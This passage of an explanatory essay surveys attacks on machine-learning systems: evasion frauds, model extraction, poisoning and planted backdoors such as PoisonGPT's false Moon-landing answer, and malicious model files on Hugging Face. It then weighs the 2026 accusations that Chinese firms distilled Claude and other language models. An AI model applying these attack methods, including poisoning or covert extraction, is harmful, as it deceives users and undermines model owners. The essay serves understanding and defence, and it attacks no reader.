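| Model extraction | Privacy attack | In use | Confidentiality of the model |

NIST uses "privacy" broadly, grouping model extraction with attacks that reveal people's personal data, because in both cases the attacker learns something the owner meant to keep secret. It treats language models and other generative systems separately because attackers can also manipulate them through written instructions.

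Kumar and colleagues called for a public catalogue of attacks, like those that security teams use for ordinary software. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, now maintains one called ATLAS. It labels each case study either an "incident" or an "exercise" carried out by researchers, and many of the best-known cases are exercises.

For evasion, the exercises include a 2019 test in which researchers at Skylight Cyber got malicious files past Cylance, an antivirus program based on machine learning. The incidents include two frauds. Two people in China used manipulated videos to get past a face-recognition check on a local tax system and collected $77 million with false invoices. In California, a fraudster made at least 180 false unemployment claims and received at least $3.4 million by using false documents to get past a service that compared selfies with driving licences.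 Neither fraud depended on small, calculated changes to pixels.

ATLAS's early case studies of model extraction are exercises. In one, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained copies of commercial translation services on the services' translations. They then used the copies to find sentences that the originals would mistranslate.

Tay is the best-known poisoning incident. In another, somebody uploaded many altered versions of one piece of ransomware to VirusTotal, a website where security companies share suspicious files. Many of the altered files could not run, but security software still classified them as ransomware. Neither incident involved a trigger. Planted behaviour appears in exercises such as PoisonGPT, a public language model that the French company Mithril Security altered in 2023 to give a false answer about the first person on the Moon but otherwise work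 normally.

Reports of "backdoored" models on public websites often describe malicious code stored in the model file rather than hidden behavior the model learned in training. Some common file formats for models can hold program code that runs as soon as someone opens the file. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Some gave an outsider control of the user's computer, which security researchers also call a backdoor.

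A learned backdoor is in the network's weights and affects only its answers, so a virus scanner has no malicious code to find. Malicious code hidden in a model file works whatever the model has learned, and its author needs no knowledge of neural networks. A file format that stores only numbers keeps out such code but leaves a learned backdoor intact. Counting the two together would make learned backdoors seem much more common in practice than the evidence shows.

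### Whether real attackers need tiny perturbations

Justin Gilmer and four colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that most papers on defences studied an abstract game rather than a specific security problem. They found no convincing situation in which an attacker would have to keep her changes too small to see. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it down. An attacker who can choose any input may only need to find an ordinary one that the model already gets wrong.

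In "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (2022), Giovanni Apruzzese and five colleagues from universities and industry examined phishing pages that had caused trouble for a commercial detector, which used deep learning to recognise imitations of well-known brands. The criminals had used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a logo, and showed no sign of having calculated gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues also pointed out that a company's model is usually one part of a larger system with other checks, while researchers tend to attack the model alone. The phishing evidence comes from one company's product, though, and a perfectly disguised page would not have been in the sample.

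The usual reply is that security depends on what attackers could do, not only on what they have done. Criminals use the easiest method that works, so they may turn to harder ones if a company blocks the easy ones. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Nicholas Carlini and eight colleagues, gives two further reasons for testing the worst case. Such tests show how badly a system could fail under unusual conditions, and they measure how far networks still are from human perception.

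This reply is a good argument for worst-case testing but not for any particular perturbation budget, since an attacker could also use cropping, masks or false documents. The records suggest that a company choosing where to spend money today should start with defences against these simpler methods.

Past misuse can also be a poor guide to future misuse. None of the five attacks that Grosse and colleagues identified in 2022 was model theft. Four years later, extraction had by far the largest reported use of the three attacks.

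### The extraction allegations of 2026

The alleged targets were language models, whose written answers carry much more information than a label. AI companies use the term distillation for training one model on another's answers. They routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and the dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of copying abilities from its Claude models. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the three companies had concentrated on reasoning, programming and the use of software tools. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers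 accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, Google had reported on 12 February a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at reproducing its Gemini model's reasoning in languages other than English. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek in a letter to the US Congress the same day.

None of the three companies Anthropic accused had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations. Critics saw a double standard. Computer Weekly pointed out that Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books used in training, and that OpenAI was facing twelve copyright cases. It asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how their own use of other people's work differed from what they were complaining about, but none replied before publication.

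In June, Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers about a larger campaign. Lawfare reports that Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to people connected with Alibaba. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that Anthropic later accused too. He called the accusation against Alibaba an attempt to hold back China's technology and said that distillation was common throughout the industry.

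Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, named seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them:

| Company | Exchanges attributed to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
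| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The figures in the table cover different periods, so they do not rank the companies fairly. The Alibaba figure also overlaps with the one from June, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice. Not every exchange copied new knowledge. Anthropic says, for example, that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

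In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios also accused Moonshot of copying from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). Anthropic's September report does little to support this claim, because it describes an attempt on Fable by Zhipu and mostly connects Moonshot with the Opus models.

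On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying from American models since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment. China's commerce ministry called the claims "groundless and legally unsound" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). At the end of the month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale copying (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

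Nearly all the published evidence comes from the accusers, who have commercial or political interests in the outcome. Several companies and three government agencies have made similar claims, which makes it more likely that large-scale copying took place, but outsiders cannot check the totals. Incident databases do not solve this problem. The AI-generated summary of *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, describes the September accusation as "industrial-scale theft", as if it were proven.

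### How much the copying achieved

The number of exchanges does not show how much a competitor gained. The alleged copying resembles the experiments in which researchers trained a new image classifier on another classifier's labels, although these companies also used their own data and methods. Nobody has alleged that they recovered a model's weights, as researchers did with small networks, or made a copy that gives the same answers as the original. In April, Kratsios wrote that the copies do not match the full abilities of the American models but are cheaper to sell, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

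The American agencies call distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build models. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but its report gives no figures for those experiments. Some supporters of sanctions are more cautious. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman accept that the size of the effect is disputed, because adding another model's answers to training does not always improve the result. They also say that Chinese companies make real advances of their own. A reader objected that this admission undermines the rest of their article, which treats copying as a serious threat to American AI. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* also favours sanctions and agrees that outsiders can hardly measure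 the gain.

Defences against copying can harm honest customers, as some defences for image classifiers did. The Next Web raises this objection to the American agencies' suggestion that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers without telling them. Anthropic reported in October that its new safeguards had cut the data available to copiers by 90% to 99%, and that one of them could block legitimate requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases, according to EconoTimes. If those figures are right, honest users are harmed far less than in the image experiments. But the figures are the company's own early results, and copiers have had little time to adapt.
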